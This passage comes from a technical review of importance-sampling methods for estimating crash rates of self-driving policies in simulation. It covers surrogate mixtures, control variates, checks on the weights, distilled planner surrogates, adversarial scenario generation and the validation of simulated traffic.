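For 90 percent confidence and a relative half-width of 0.3, substituting this into the formula for the number of tests gives a minimum of $30\,\{\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})-1\}$ tests. Adding 2.3 to the divergence multiplies this minimum by about ten.

In the two-region example, a quarter of the policy's natural crashes lie in region A and three quarters in region B. If region B keeps its natural probability, the divergence is

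$$0.25\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.01}+0.75\,\ln\frac{0.75}{3\times10^{-7}}\approx0.8+11.0$$

Nearly all of the total comes from region B, so a surrogate that predicted region A perfectly would barely reduce it. The inequality gives only a lower limit, about 4 million tests, which is well below the 56 million actually needed.

For an exact figure, Feng and colleagues use another measure, the χ²-divergence:

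$$\sigma^2=\mu^2\,D_{\chi^2}\left(q^*(x_c)\,\|\,q(x_c)\right)+D(x_c\,\|\,x),\qquad D_{\chi^2}(q^*\|q)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\frac{q^*}{q}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x_c$ stands for the altered manoeuvres, and the last term covers risk that depends on the rest of the traffic. Without that term, the χ²-divergence in the example is about 1.9 million, and multiplying it by 30 gives the 56 million again. It is much larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it squares the ratio of the two distributions, so a few very large weights dominate it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces their influence, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from both divergences.

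The χ²-divergence can also overstate how many samples are needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ samples are often enough. One example uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate a property of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The paper's formulas give about 3,700 samples by the Kullback–Leibler rule (to within a factor of about 50 either way) and 2.8 million by the variance.

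Their rule assumes that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, which they do not when the policy's crashes fall into two such different groups. In the two-region example, $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ is about 140,000, and a run of that many tests would produce only 0.04 crashes in region B on average. The full theorem accounts for this with a term for crashes of unusually large weight. That term disappears at about 44 million tests, which is the relevant figure for a tester worried about missed failures, and the theorem then guarantees an average error of at most 24 percent.

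Nobody can calculate either divergence before the test, because $q^*$ consists of the crashes the tester is looking for. Estimating the variance from the test results doesn't solve the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below the tolerance, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Their proof is mainly of conceptual interest, since with a tolerance of 0.1 their limit on the sample size is about 10³⁰³. In the more practical coin example, the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof for error estimates divided by another estimate, such as the relative half-width, but region B shows that the relative half-width can fail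 too.

### A surrogate that was too careful

Yang and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure in a 2024 study. In their scenario, the vehicle under test passes two cars in the neighbouring lane. The second is stuck behind a slower leader and may pull out in front of the vehicle under test, which may then hit it from behind. Each run lasts up to 20 seconds, in 0.1-second steps.

In their 2022 study, Yang, Sun and colleagues used the IDM and two versions of the full velocity difference model as surrogates. The latter model sets a car's acceleration from the closing speed and the difference between the car's speed and the speed that suits the gap. The aggressive version could brake at no more than 1 m/s², while the study lists a braking limit of 6 m/s² for the conservative version.

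The vehicle under test was also an IDM. When the team built the NADE from the conservative surrogate alone, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate in natural traffic. They attribute this to the surrogate driving more carefully than the vehicle, which made the NADE leave out some scenarios in which the vehicle crashed. The natural share $\varepsilon$ would eventually correct the estimate, but their run was too short for that. Neither driver was a neural network, so a difference between two formulas was enough to cause the problem. The result also supports the earlier advice to set the surrogate's braking limit too low rather than too high.

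With all three surrogates in equal shares, the NADE agreed with natural traffic for the IDM, a second IDM with different, calibrated settings, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with PPO.

Mixing the surrogates also slows the growth of the weights. If a moment is critical for only one of the three surrogates, the other two leave the traffic natural, so a manoeuvre with zero challenge keeps ⅔ + ε/3 of its natural probability. At ε = 0.1, that is 70 percent, compared with 10 percent under the one surrogate alone. After six such manoeuvres, the weight is 8.5 instead of a million.

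### Fitting the mixture to the policy

Giving every surrogate an equal share wastes tests on those that drive nothing like the policy, so Yang and colleagues adjust the shares to the vehicle under test. They first define a surrogate-to-real gap for each manoeuvre in each traffic state. If $Q$ is the manoeuvre's real challenge to that vehicle and $Q_\alpha$ is the challenge that the mixture predicts, the gap is $|Q - Q_\alpha| / Q_\alpha$. It is zero if both are zero, and infinite if only $Q_\alpha$ is zero.

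If the mixture assigns a challenge of 0.2 to a cut-in and the real value is 0.3, the gap is 0.5. If the mixture assigns zero and the real value is 0.01, the absolute error is ten times smaller, but the gap is infinite, as it is everywhere in region B.

The program learns $Q$ by running the vehicle. It starts each run in a state that at least one surrogate rates as dangerous, because starting in ordinary traffic would rarely produce a crash to learn from. At each step, it favours manoeuvres that are common in natural driving and that either have a large gap or have been tried only a few times. When a run ends in a crash, the program works backwards and raises the estimated challenge of the manoeuvres that led to it, skipping states that no surrogate rates as dangerous.

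After each run, a regression finds the three shares $\alpha_j$ whose combined prediction comes closest to what the program has learned:

$$\min_\alpha\ \tfrac12\sum_{(s,a)}\left[Q(s,a)-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\alpha_jQ_j(s,a)\right]^2,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

The sum covers the dangerous states $s$ and manoeuvres $a$ that the program has tried, and $Q_j$ is the challenge according to surrogate $j$. The program stops when the shares settle, then builds the final NADE from them.

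The shares in the table are in the order IDM, aggressive, conservative. The test counts are averages for reaching a relative half-width of 0.3.

| | IDM | Calibrated IDM | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in natural traffic | 1.23 × 10⁸ | 7.01 × 10⁷ | 1.57 × 10⁸ |
| Tests with equal shares | 4.46 × 10⁶ | 1.94 × 10⁶ | 5.74 × 10⁶ |
| Fitted shares | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 | 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 |
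| Extra tests to fit the shares | 3.8 × 10⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁴ |
| Tests with fitted shares | 2.78 × 10⁶ | 1.52 × 10⁶ | 3.67 × 10⁶ |

For the PPO policy, fitting the shares took 35,000 tests and saved about two million, a reduction of 36 percent. The IDM column is a check on the method, because the correct shares are 1, 0 and 0, and the regression came close. It also shows that a better surrogate can reduce testing only so far. Even when the mixture was almost entirely an exact copy of the vehicle, testing was only 44 times faster than in natural traffic.

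The PPO result is the most relevant to learned policies, but the shares only show which blend of the three surrogates fits best, and the best blend may still fit badly. The final regression error is worth publishing with the shares because it measures how well the blend matches the policy. Reducing a share can also make failures harder to find. When only the aggressive surrogate predicts a crash, cutting its share from a third to 0.02 makes the NADE about 17 times less likely to use that prediction. If the 35,000 fitting runs missed a weakness that only this surrogate had predicted, testing with the fitted mixture would be less likely to reveal it than testing with equal shares.

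Fitting also can't find a failure that all three surrogates miss, because the program neither starts in such states nor updates its estimates there. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume in their convergence proof that at least one surrogate predicts danger wherever the vehicle can crash, and they advise choosing surrogates diverse enough to satisfy this assumption. Their own three surrogates are all car-following formulas, none of which can produce a swerve. This was enough for a scenario in which the only possible crash is from behind, but three such formulas would all miss the swerve in region B.

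### Adjusting the results afterwards

The same group has another way of using several surrogates, which needs no extra tests. After the NADE has finished, the tester subtracts a control variate from each weighted result. This is a quantity that is correlated with the result and has a known average. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average result.

Here the control variates come from the surrogates themselves. Let $q_1,\dots,q_J$ be the sampling distributions built from the individual surrogates and $q_\alpha$ their mixture. When the scenarios come from $q_\alpha$, the quantity $q_j(X)/q_\alpha(X)-1$ averages zero, so the tester can subtract any multiple of it:

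$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\mathbb{I}_F(X_i)\,p(X_i)}{q_\alpha(X_i)}-\sum_{j=1}^J\beta_j\left(\frac{q_j(X_i)}{q_\alpha(X_i)}-1\right)\right]$$

A regression on the finished results chooses the multiples $\beta_j$. The benefit is clearest if one surrogate happens to be perfect, so that $q_1=\mathbb{I}_F\,p/\mu$. Every weighted result then equals $\mu\,q_1/q_\alpha$. With $\beta_1=\mu$ and the other multiples at zero, each adjusted result is

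$$\mu\,\frac{q_1}{q_\alpha}-\mu\left(\frac{q_1}{q_\alpha}-1\right)=\mu$$

All the noise disappears, no matter how bad the other surrogates in the mixture are, so a tester can include several poor surrogates as a precaution with much less downside.

Long scenarios are difficult to handle because each time step could have come from any of the surrogates. With ten surrogates and 10 seconds at ten steps a second, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to fit. Yang and colleagues therefore use only the critical moments, which is why they call the control variates "sparse". With three surrogates and six critical moments, there are 729 combinations. They sort the tests by the number of critical moments, run a separate regression in each group and add up the results. Fitting the multiples to the same tests they adjust introduces a bias that is normally negligible.

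Testing an IDM in the overtaking scenario took 1.21 × 10⁸ tests in natural traffic, 6.76 × 10⁶ in a NADE with mixed surrogates and 5.92 × 10⁵ after the adjustment. The adjustment thus cut the number of tests by a further factor of 11. Averaged over 200 reshufflings of the results, the counts were 1.20 × 10⁸, 8.71 × 10⁶ and 1.29 × 10⁶. These averages put the adjustment's factor at about 7, which is probably the better estimate.

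Yang and colleagues then changed one setting of the vehicle under test to twelve different values. The factor averaged 10 across them. It was lowest, at 6.8, when the vehicle was identical to one of the surrogates, and rose as high as 13.4 when it differed from them. The factor was higher with a mismatch because the mismatch slowed the plain NADE more than the adjusted one. For a vehicle with settings calibrated to other driving data, the factor was 7.3. All of these vehicles were IDMs, so the results are weak evidence about a neural network.

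The earlier conference paper reports a larger gain, but it is less impressive than it sounds. To reach a relative half-width of 0.1, Yang and colleagues needed 55,000 tests in natural traffic, 385 in the NADE and 12 after the adjustment. The first count implies a crash rate of about one in 200, which is far from rare, and 12 results are too few for a trustworthy confidence interval. The better evidence is that a hundred repetitions of the experiment gave an average gain of 28, with a standard deviation of 6.

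Control variates would make the two-region problem worse. The regression can only use crashes that occurred, and after 100,000 tests these all come from region A. With a good surrogate for region A, the adjustment would remove nearly all the remaining noise. The estimate would stay at 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the true rate, but its relative half-width would be close to zero, making the tester more confident in it.

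### Checks on the weights

Some checks need only the weights already recorded. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this share over repeated runs, and accepting the result only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. A tester can also compute this share using only the crashes. If one crash provides a third of the estimated crash rate, the estimate depends heavily on whether that crash happened to be sampled.

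The average weight over all the tests, including the harmless ones, should also be close to 1, because the weights convert the NADE back into natural traffic, whose probabilities add up to 1. An average of 0.6 would mean that the tests so far represent only about 60 percent of natural traffic.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted crashes that would give the same precision:

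$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is most useful next to the raw crash count, since a thousand crashes with an effective size of 30 means that a small minority of them determines the result. Otherwise it adds little to the relative half-width, which is about 1.645/√n_eff by the earlier approximation, so a half-width of 0.3 always corresponds to an effective size of about 30. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the close relation between the effective sample size of a full set of weights and the χ²-divergence, but the tester can calculate the effective size only from scenarios that the NADE has sampled.

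Passing these checks is only weak evidence that there is no problem, although failing any of them is good evidence that there is one. In the two-region example, the largest crash weight is a thousandth of the total, the effective sample size is 1,000, and region B is too small a part of natural traffic to change the average weight noticeably. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own check, in which one of $N$ outcomes has half of the target probability but the sampler picks all outcomes equally often. Until the sampler picks that outcome, every weight is the same and the largest share looks reassuringly small.

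### Checks that need new tests

A tester can run some of the tests in purely natural traffic, with no altered manoeuvres at all. If a fraction $\delta$ of the tests are natural and the rest come from the NADE, the correct weight for any test is

$$w'=\frac{1}{\delta+(1-\delta)/w}$$

where $w$ is its weight in the NADE alone. This can never exceed $1/\delta$. With a tenth of the tests natural, the largest possible weight is 10, even for a crash that follows six critical moments and would otherwise have a weight of a million. The price is that crashes the surrogate does predict occur about 10 percent less often. Renganathan and Booth recommend weights of this form, calculated from the whole mixture, for combining samples from different distributions. They also mix natural sampling into their own method, because a sampler guided only by a fitted statistical model can miss isolated failure regions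 altogether.

But natural tests will not find region B quickly. If $n$ natural tests produce no crash, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below about $3/n$. Ten thousand tests without a crash therefore rule out only rates above 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times region B's probability. Ruling out region B would take ten million tests. That may be practical in a fast highway simulator, but at ten seconds per test it would take one processor about three years.

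A second surrogate is usually a better use of the same effort. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on one surrogate because its driving may differ too much from that of the vehicle under test. The second surrogate has to fail differently from the first, because agreement between similar surrogates is less reassuring. If the first was an IDM, an IDM with new settings is a poor choice. A driver that can swerve, an earlier version of the policy, or a network trained to imitate the policy would be better. The tester runs the whole evaluation again with the second surrogate and compares the two crash rates. If the second surrogate predicts region B, the new estimate will be three or four times the old one, depending on whether it also predicts region A. A missed region lowers an estimate, so the higher figure is safer to believe unless it depends on a single heavy crash.

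Testers should also list every crash that the surrogate did not predict, meaning one with no critical moment in the preceding seconds or one that followed manoeuvres with zero challenge. One such crash in 100,000 tests deserves a full investigation. If its weight is 1, a 95 percent interval for the rate of such crashes runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so even the lower end is more than double the total crash rate measured in region A. Near misses are also worth listing because they are more common. If the policy has a hundred near misses in region B for every crash there, 100,000 tests should include about three near misses from that region, compared with 0.03 crashes.

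The tester can also attack the policy directly, using one of the searches described earlier, and then check without further driving how the NADE would have treated the resulting crashes. For each crash, the tester converts the background car's path into the NADE's 33 manoeuvres, then looks up how often humans make them and what challenge the surrogate gave them. If human drivers never make one of the manoeuvres, the crash does not affect the measured rate. If humans make all of them and the surrogate gave every one zero challenge, the tester has found part of region B and can correct the surrogate before running the evaluation again.

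## Making the surrogate from the learned policy

A mixture of rule-based surrogates can predict only the failures that at least one of its formulas would produce. A surrogate made from the learned policy should share more of the policy's failures, but it requires more access to the software and usually more computation.

If the policy takes little compute to run, the tester can search on the policy itself without a surrogate, as Hanselmann and colleagues did with AIM-BEV. A policy that works from camera images takes much more compute to test, because every trial needs a new video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam and colleagues put the compute for a 5.4-second scene filmed by six cameras at 1.4 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). One attack takes about sixty trials, so finding 50 attacks would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

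### Copying the planning head

An end-to-end planner has a perception module, which turns images into features (an internal description of the scene, in numbers), and a planning head, which turns the features into a path. Seyam and colleagues copy the planning head, freeze its weights and replace the perception module with a small network called an adapter:

$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}(A_\theta(b))$$

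Here $b$ is the true state of the scene: the position and recent motion of every road user, the lanes, the car's own motion and the navigation command. The adapter $A_\theta$ converts $b$ into features, and the head $f_{\text{head}}$ plans from them. Training a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one is called distillation. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, while the two planners in the study, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, have 86 and 92 million.

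To train the adapter, the team ran the real planner on nuScenes recordings and saved its features $c$ and its planned path $\tau$. The adapter then learned to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda_f\,\lVert A_\theta(b)-c\rVert^2+\lambda_t\,\lVert\hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda_f$ = 1 and $\lambda_t$ = 0.1. The first term keeps the adapter's features close to those of real perception, and the second keeps the surrogate's path close to the planner's. With the second term alone, the adapter could produce features unlike any that the head normally receives, as long as the path came out right on the training scenes.

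The search can now calculate gradients without rendering anything. It adjusts the acceleration and steering of one background car, the attacker, and a bicycle model turns these into a path. The objective draws the attacker towards the surrogate's planned path and makes the two cars arrive at the same time. Other terms keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The surrogate replans at several moments as the attacker moves, so the attack accounts for the surrogate's reactions.

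Such a search tends to find the same attack repeatedly, so the program uses a method called MAP-Elites. It sorts attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by approach angle and time gap at contact, and keeps the attack in each cell that came closest to the planner's car. Each recorded scene contributes only the closest attack overall.

The escape filter holds the attacker's path fixed and, after a one-second reaction delay, searches for a path that stays at least 4 m from the attacker. It rejected the 15 percent of attacks for which it found no such path. The delay makes the filter more realistic than one with instant reactions, but like STRIVE's filter, it still uses the attacker's whole future path. The 4 m margin may also reject some scenes that a driver could have escaped by a smaller margin.

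Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering them took another 70. The method needs the planner's weights and internal features, so it suits a developer better than an outside tester. Someone who can only run the planner would have to imitate its paths, as STRIVE does.

### How closely the copy matched

Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner at 5,119 moments of ordinary driving, using real images. The surrogate's path differed from the planner's about as much as the planner's differed from the human driver's. The ratio of the two differences was 1.02 for SparseDrive and 1.12 for DiffusionDrive. They also checked whether the surrogate's and planner's paths led to collisions at the same moments. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

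| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's path collides | 82 | 68 |
| Surrogate's path collides | 78 | 55 |
| Both collide | 47 | 37 |
| Transfer rate | 60% | 67% |
| Failure coverage | 57% | 54% |

When the surrogate's plan had a collision, the planner's plan was 38 or 51 times as likely to have one as it usually was (about 1.5 percent). The surrogate is therefore a good guide to where to look for the planner's collisions. But it missed nearly half of them, even though it used the planner's own decision-making network. The counts are small, so each coverage figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

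Coverage this low would seriously limit a NADE. Suppose the surrogate assigns zero challenge to every manoeuvre behind a share $m$ of the policy's natural crashes. Each of those crashes has a weight of at least 1, so for a crash rate $\mu$ the tester needs at least about $30\,m/\mu$ tests, compared with $30/\mu$ in natural traffic. If $m$ is 0.46, the test can be at most 2.2 times faster. A real NADE might do better, because a surrogate with some randomness would give a narrow miss some probability of a crash, but nobody has tested a distilled surrogate in this role.

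The rendered attacks gave similar results. The original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. These figures only approximate transfer rates, because the search chose attacks by how close they came to the car. They are also no higher than the rates *Challenger* measured between different camera-based models, though *Challenger* counted a scene as a failure after a single bad plan.

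### Transfer of training benefit

Seyam and colleagues built the scenes mainly as training data. They froze each planner's perception and trained its planning head on the 50 scenes mixed with ordinary driving, using the escape path as the correct answer. They then tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles from real recordings. The table gives collision rates in percent, averaged over three training runs except in the first row.

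| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from small path errors | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted dangers | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| *Challenger*-style traffic | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2 | 19.2 |

Each planner improved most when it trained on the scenes found with its own surrogate. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's, while DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes and only 6.7 with SparseDrive's. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking.

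DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 30.8 percent in scenes built by attacking a different planner, the same as in scripted scenes that the team had given the same kind of escape path as their own. Of the 15.1-point difference between the original scripted scenes and those built by attacking DiffusionDrive itself, the better escape path accounts for 3.5 points and the choice of attack for 11.6.

This experiment measures how much training benefit transfers, not how often failures transfer. A planner may crash in a scene and learn little from it, or avoid a crash and still learn from an escape path with more clearance. The benefit also depends on the planner's design. *CriticalScenes* (2026) found that SparseDrive and UniAD benefited very differently from training on generated dangers, possibly because SparseDrive had gained a set of ready-made evasive paths. Adding those paths without further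 training made SparseDrive's closed-loop driving worse.

Measuring whether failures transfer would require running the original SparseDrive in DiffusionDrive's 50 scenes and the original DiffusionDrive in SparseDrive's. The videos already exist, so this would take little extra work. If both planners crashed about as often in the other's scenes as in their own, the surrogates would be interchangeable for testing, though they are not for training.

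The fine-tuned planners also show that gains on an open-loop test may not carry over to closed-loop driving. Training DiffusionDrive on *Challenger*-style traffic gave it the best collision rate on the *Challenger* test, 0.63 percent, down from 1.67 percent. The same training brought no improvement in NeuroNCAP, where the car follows its plan.

### Reusing searches from earlier versions

Driving software changes often, and most searches for adversarial tests start over after each change. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reuse the adversaries that attacked earlier versions. Each adversary is a network that, for a given traffic state, estimates the value of every available disturbance, such as a pedestrian stepping left. A disturbance has a high value if it is likely to lead to a crash without unusual behaviour.

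The new adversary combines the old estimates with one it learns from scratch:

$$Q(s,d)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,d)$$

$Q_0$ is the new estimate of the value of disturbance $d$ in state $s$, and $Q_1$ to $Q_k$ are the estimates from the searches on $k$ earlier versions. The weights $w$ sum to 1 and depend on the state $s$, so the adversary can rely on the estimate from version 3 at one point in a scene and the one from version 7 at another. If none of the old estimates helps, the adversary can shift the weight to the new one. The method needs only the saved adversaries and a simulator that runs the driving software, not access to the software's internals.

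An old weakness may also reappear in a different form. A car that once failed to detect pedestrians on its left may now fail to detect them on its right. In a second version of the method, the adversary learns one linear transformation of the state that enters each old network and another of the values that come out, which lets it apply an old attack in a new direction.

Corso and Kochenderfer tried both versions on four sequences of tests. In the grid sequences, an adversary chases an agent across a small board. In the driving sequences, a pedestrian crosses in front of an IDM car with a blind spot.

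| Sequence | What changed each time | Training steps compared with starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving agent | Ten saved versions of a learned agent | Up to 50% fewer on some tasks |
| Grid, comparable agents | New walls and rewards | More with the basic method, up to 50% fewer with transformations |
| Driving, improving car | Blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° | Over 90% fewer in some cases |
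| Driving, comparable cars | Blind spots of 3° to 9° in different directions | Fewer with transformations than with the basic method on many tasks |

The saving was largest where adjacent versions shared part of the same blind spot, because much of the old attack still worked. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary was less successful: it started well but usually ended up performing worse than an adversary trained from scratch. The savings don't count the earlier searches, which is reasonable when the developer has already had to test those versions.

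These results are weak evidence about learned driving policies. The only learned policy in the study moves around a grid, and shrinking a blind spot is a much simpler change than retraining a network, which can remove one weakness and create another. Old adversaries would help little in finding a failure unlike any in the earlier versions. If they produced many familiar crashes, a tester with limited time might stop before training the new estimate long enough to find that failure.

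In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues had used previous versions differently, training a classifier on earlier failures to predict which starting conditions would make the current version fail. This classifier is a surrogate in the statistical sense. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes similar models that predict the smallest distance to a pedestrian and the shortest time to a collision. Such models take little compute to run, but Corso and Kochenderfer point out that Uesato's classifier cannot handle an adversary that makes a new decision at every step.

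### Fitting the adversary to the driver

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which alternates between training a driving policy and training its adversary. The adversary is a network, pretrained on recorded human traffic, that generates possible paths for one background car. ADV-0 doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients, but it has to run the policy many times.

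For each scene, the generator proposes 32 paths. Simulating the policy's response to all of them would be slow, so ADV-0 compares each path with up to five recent drives by the policy in the same scene:

$$\hat J(Y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(E_i,Y),\qquad P(Y_k)=\frac{e^{-\hat J(Y_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J(Y_j)/T}}$$

$E_i$ is one of the saved drives, $Y$ is a proposed path for the background car, and $R$ is a simple geometric score that rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Paths that lower the policy's estimated score are more likely to be chosen, and a lower temperature $T$ concentrates the choice on the paths with the lowest scores. The saved drives act as a crude surrogate because they repeat what the policy did recently and cannot react to the new path.

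The generator is then fine-tuned on pairs of its own proposed paths to raise the probability of the path in each pair that hurts the policy more. A penalty discourages paths that move too far from human-like traffic. Because the score covers the whole drive, the adversary also finds failures without a collision, such as the policy stalling at a junction.

The study simulated 12,800 proposed paths against reactive policies to check the shortcut. The policy scored an average of 43.2 against a random proposal, 29.9 against the one ADV-0 ranked worst, and 27.6 against the one that was actually worst. The shortcut achieved about 85 percent of the possible reduction from the random-proposal score. A million training steps, including training the driving policy, took 5.9 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 4.5 hours without fine-tuning the generator.

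The study then attacked three drivers: one that repeated its recorded path, an IDM, and a policy trained with PPO on recorded traffic. In each scene, the driver first drove among recorded vehicles. The program then chose the worst of 32 adversarial paths for that drive, held it fixed, and ran the driver again. The driver that repeated its path crashed in 91.1 percent of scenes. The table gives the collision rates, in percent, for the two drivers that could react.

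| Background car's path | IDM | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Chosen by the generator's own probabilities | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Worst of 32, generator not fine-tuned | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Worst of 32, generator fine-tuned | 45.8 | 40.7 |

Most of the increase came from choosing the worst path for that driver, and fine-tuning the generator added only 4 to 6 points. The last row averages six generators, each fine-tuned against a policy trained with a different algorithm. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* attributes the gain to exploiting specific weaknesses of each policy, but the results for the individual generators do not support this. The generator fine-tuned against a PPO policy was the weakest of the six against the PPO driver, at 39.1 percent, while the other five ranged from 40.3 to 42.0. Fine-tuning also increased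 the IDM's crashes by more than the PPO driver's, although none of the generators had trained against an IDM.

The generators seem to have learned to drive in ways that are dangerous to most drivers. However, the PPO driver in the test had learned from recorded traffic alone, so it may have differed from the PPO policy used in fine-tuning. Still, the result contrasts with DiffusionDrive's large benefit from scenes made for it. Fitting an adversary to one policy may be more worthwhile when that policy's weaknesses are unusual.

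### Comparing two policies

Tests fitted to one policy can give a distorted comparison with another. Suppose a tester builds one set of tests against policy A and another against policy B, with these made-up crash rates:

| | Tests fitted to A | Tests fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A crashes | 60% | 25% |
| Policy B crashes | 20% | 50% |

A looks three times as dangerous as B on the first set but half as dangerous on the second. Testing each policy only on its own set gives rates of 60 percent for A and 50 percent for B, but the difference could come from a more successful search against A. Pooling the sets treats the policies more evenly, though the comparison still depends on how many tests of each kind the pool contains.

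Importance weights solve this problem in principle. If the tester builds one NADE from a surrogate of A and another from a surrogate of B, both weighted crash rates refer to the same natural traffic. They can then be compared directly, provided each test is long enough and neither surrogate misses a large group of failures. The scenes from Seyam and ADV-0 have no such weights, so their crash rates cannot be corrected this way.

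Another option is to test both policies on a common set built without reference to either. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds tests from requirements that a language model drafts in a formal notation for events over time. On 64 cases of a lead vehicle braking, Flow Planner failed 42 percent of the time and Diffusion Planner 11 percent. When one constant in the specification was set to its default value, the failure rates on the same cases were 13 and 8 percent. The planners ranked the same way, but the gap between them shrank from 31 points to 5. A common set is fairer than a tailored one, but its severity still affects how different two policies look.

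Policies can also rank differently in adversarial tests than in ordinary traffic. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) ran two planners in the same 25 scenes with an added car that cut in and braked. The planner that did better without the added car declined more when the car was present. The set is small, and the study's diffusion model both plans and generates scenarios, so repeating the comparison with scenes from an unrelated generator would be useful.

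ADV-0 trained policies by five methods and tested them in recorded traffic and under four adversarial generators. When crash rates were averaged over six learning algorithms, the methods ranked almost the same in all five tests. The only differences were two swaps, both between methods whose crash rates were less than half a point apart. Agreement across several generators is much stronger evidence than a better result against one, especially if one of the policies trained against that generator.

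An adversary that reacts may need less fitting. When the planner changed, the frozen adversary of Xiao and colleagues still produced mostly avoidable collisions, though perhaps fewer of them, and its collisions on roundabouts were harder to attribute to the planner. A sensible compromise is to compare policies on a common set of tests and separately use tailored attacks to look for each policy's weaknesses.

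### Failures of perception

The distilled surrogate receives the true position of every vehicle, so it cannot fail to detect one. Seyam and colleagues justify this with an analysis of crashes in NeuroNCAP. In 95.9 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8 percent of SparseDrive's, the planner had detected the other vehicle at least half of the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. Lowering that threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised DiffusionDrive's share only to 97.8 percent, and raising it to 0.7 reduced the share only to 89.3 percent.

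Most crashes in those scenarios were therefore planning failures by this measure. But a crash caused by misjudging the speed of a detected car would still count as a planning failure. The result also comes from scenarios designed around dangerous vehicles. Perception failures could cause a much larger share of crashes in scenes chosen for glare, darkness or partly hidden pedestrians.

Such failures may also be specific to one network. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that small changes to camera images, designed to mislead one planner, had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and only a partial effect on related ones. Neither an IDM nor a distilled planning head could have predicted these failures, since neither uses the image.

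A tester could record the real planner's errors in position and speed and add similar errors to the surrogate's inputs to make it more realistic. Adaptive stress testing already searches over measurement errors for an IDM. This would cover ordinary inaccuracy, but the errors would also have to depend on the scene, because a detector that loses a car in low sun loses it for several seconds at a time. The tester has to run the complete policy on images to find out which scenes cause such failures.

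## Validating the surrounding traffic

The importance weights of a NADE convert its results to the simulated traffic of the NDE, not to the real road. If short-range cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the NDE, the weighted crash rate will include only half of the crashes they cause. A longer test or a better surrogate won't correct this error, so the tester has to validate the traffic separately.

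### Measures of realism

To validate simulated traffic, testers run it and compare its statistics with those of recorded driving. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, did this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. For ordinary driving, they compared speeds, distances between vehicles and how drivers gave way on entering. For dangerous driving, they compared near misses and the rate, type and severity of crashes. They measured near misses by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a small patch of road and another entering it.

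A common way to compare two distributions is the Hellinger distance:

$$D_H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of recorded observations that fall in interval $x$ (gaps of 20 to 21 m, for example) and $Q(x)$ is the simulated share. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

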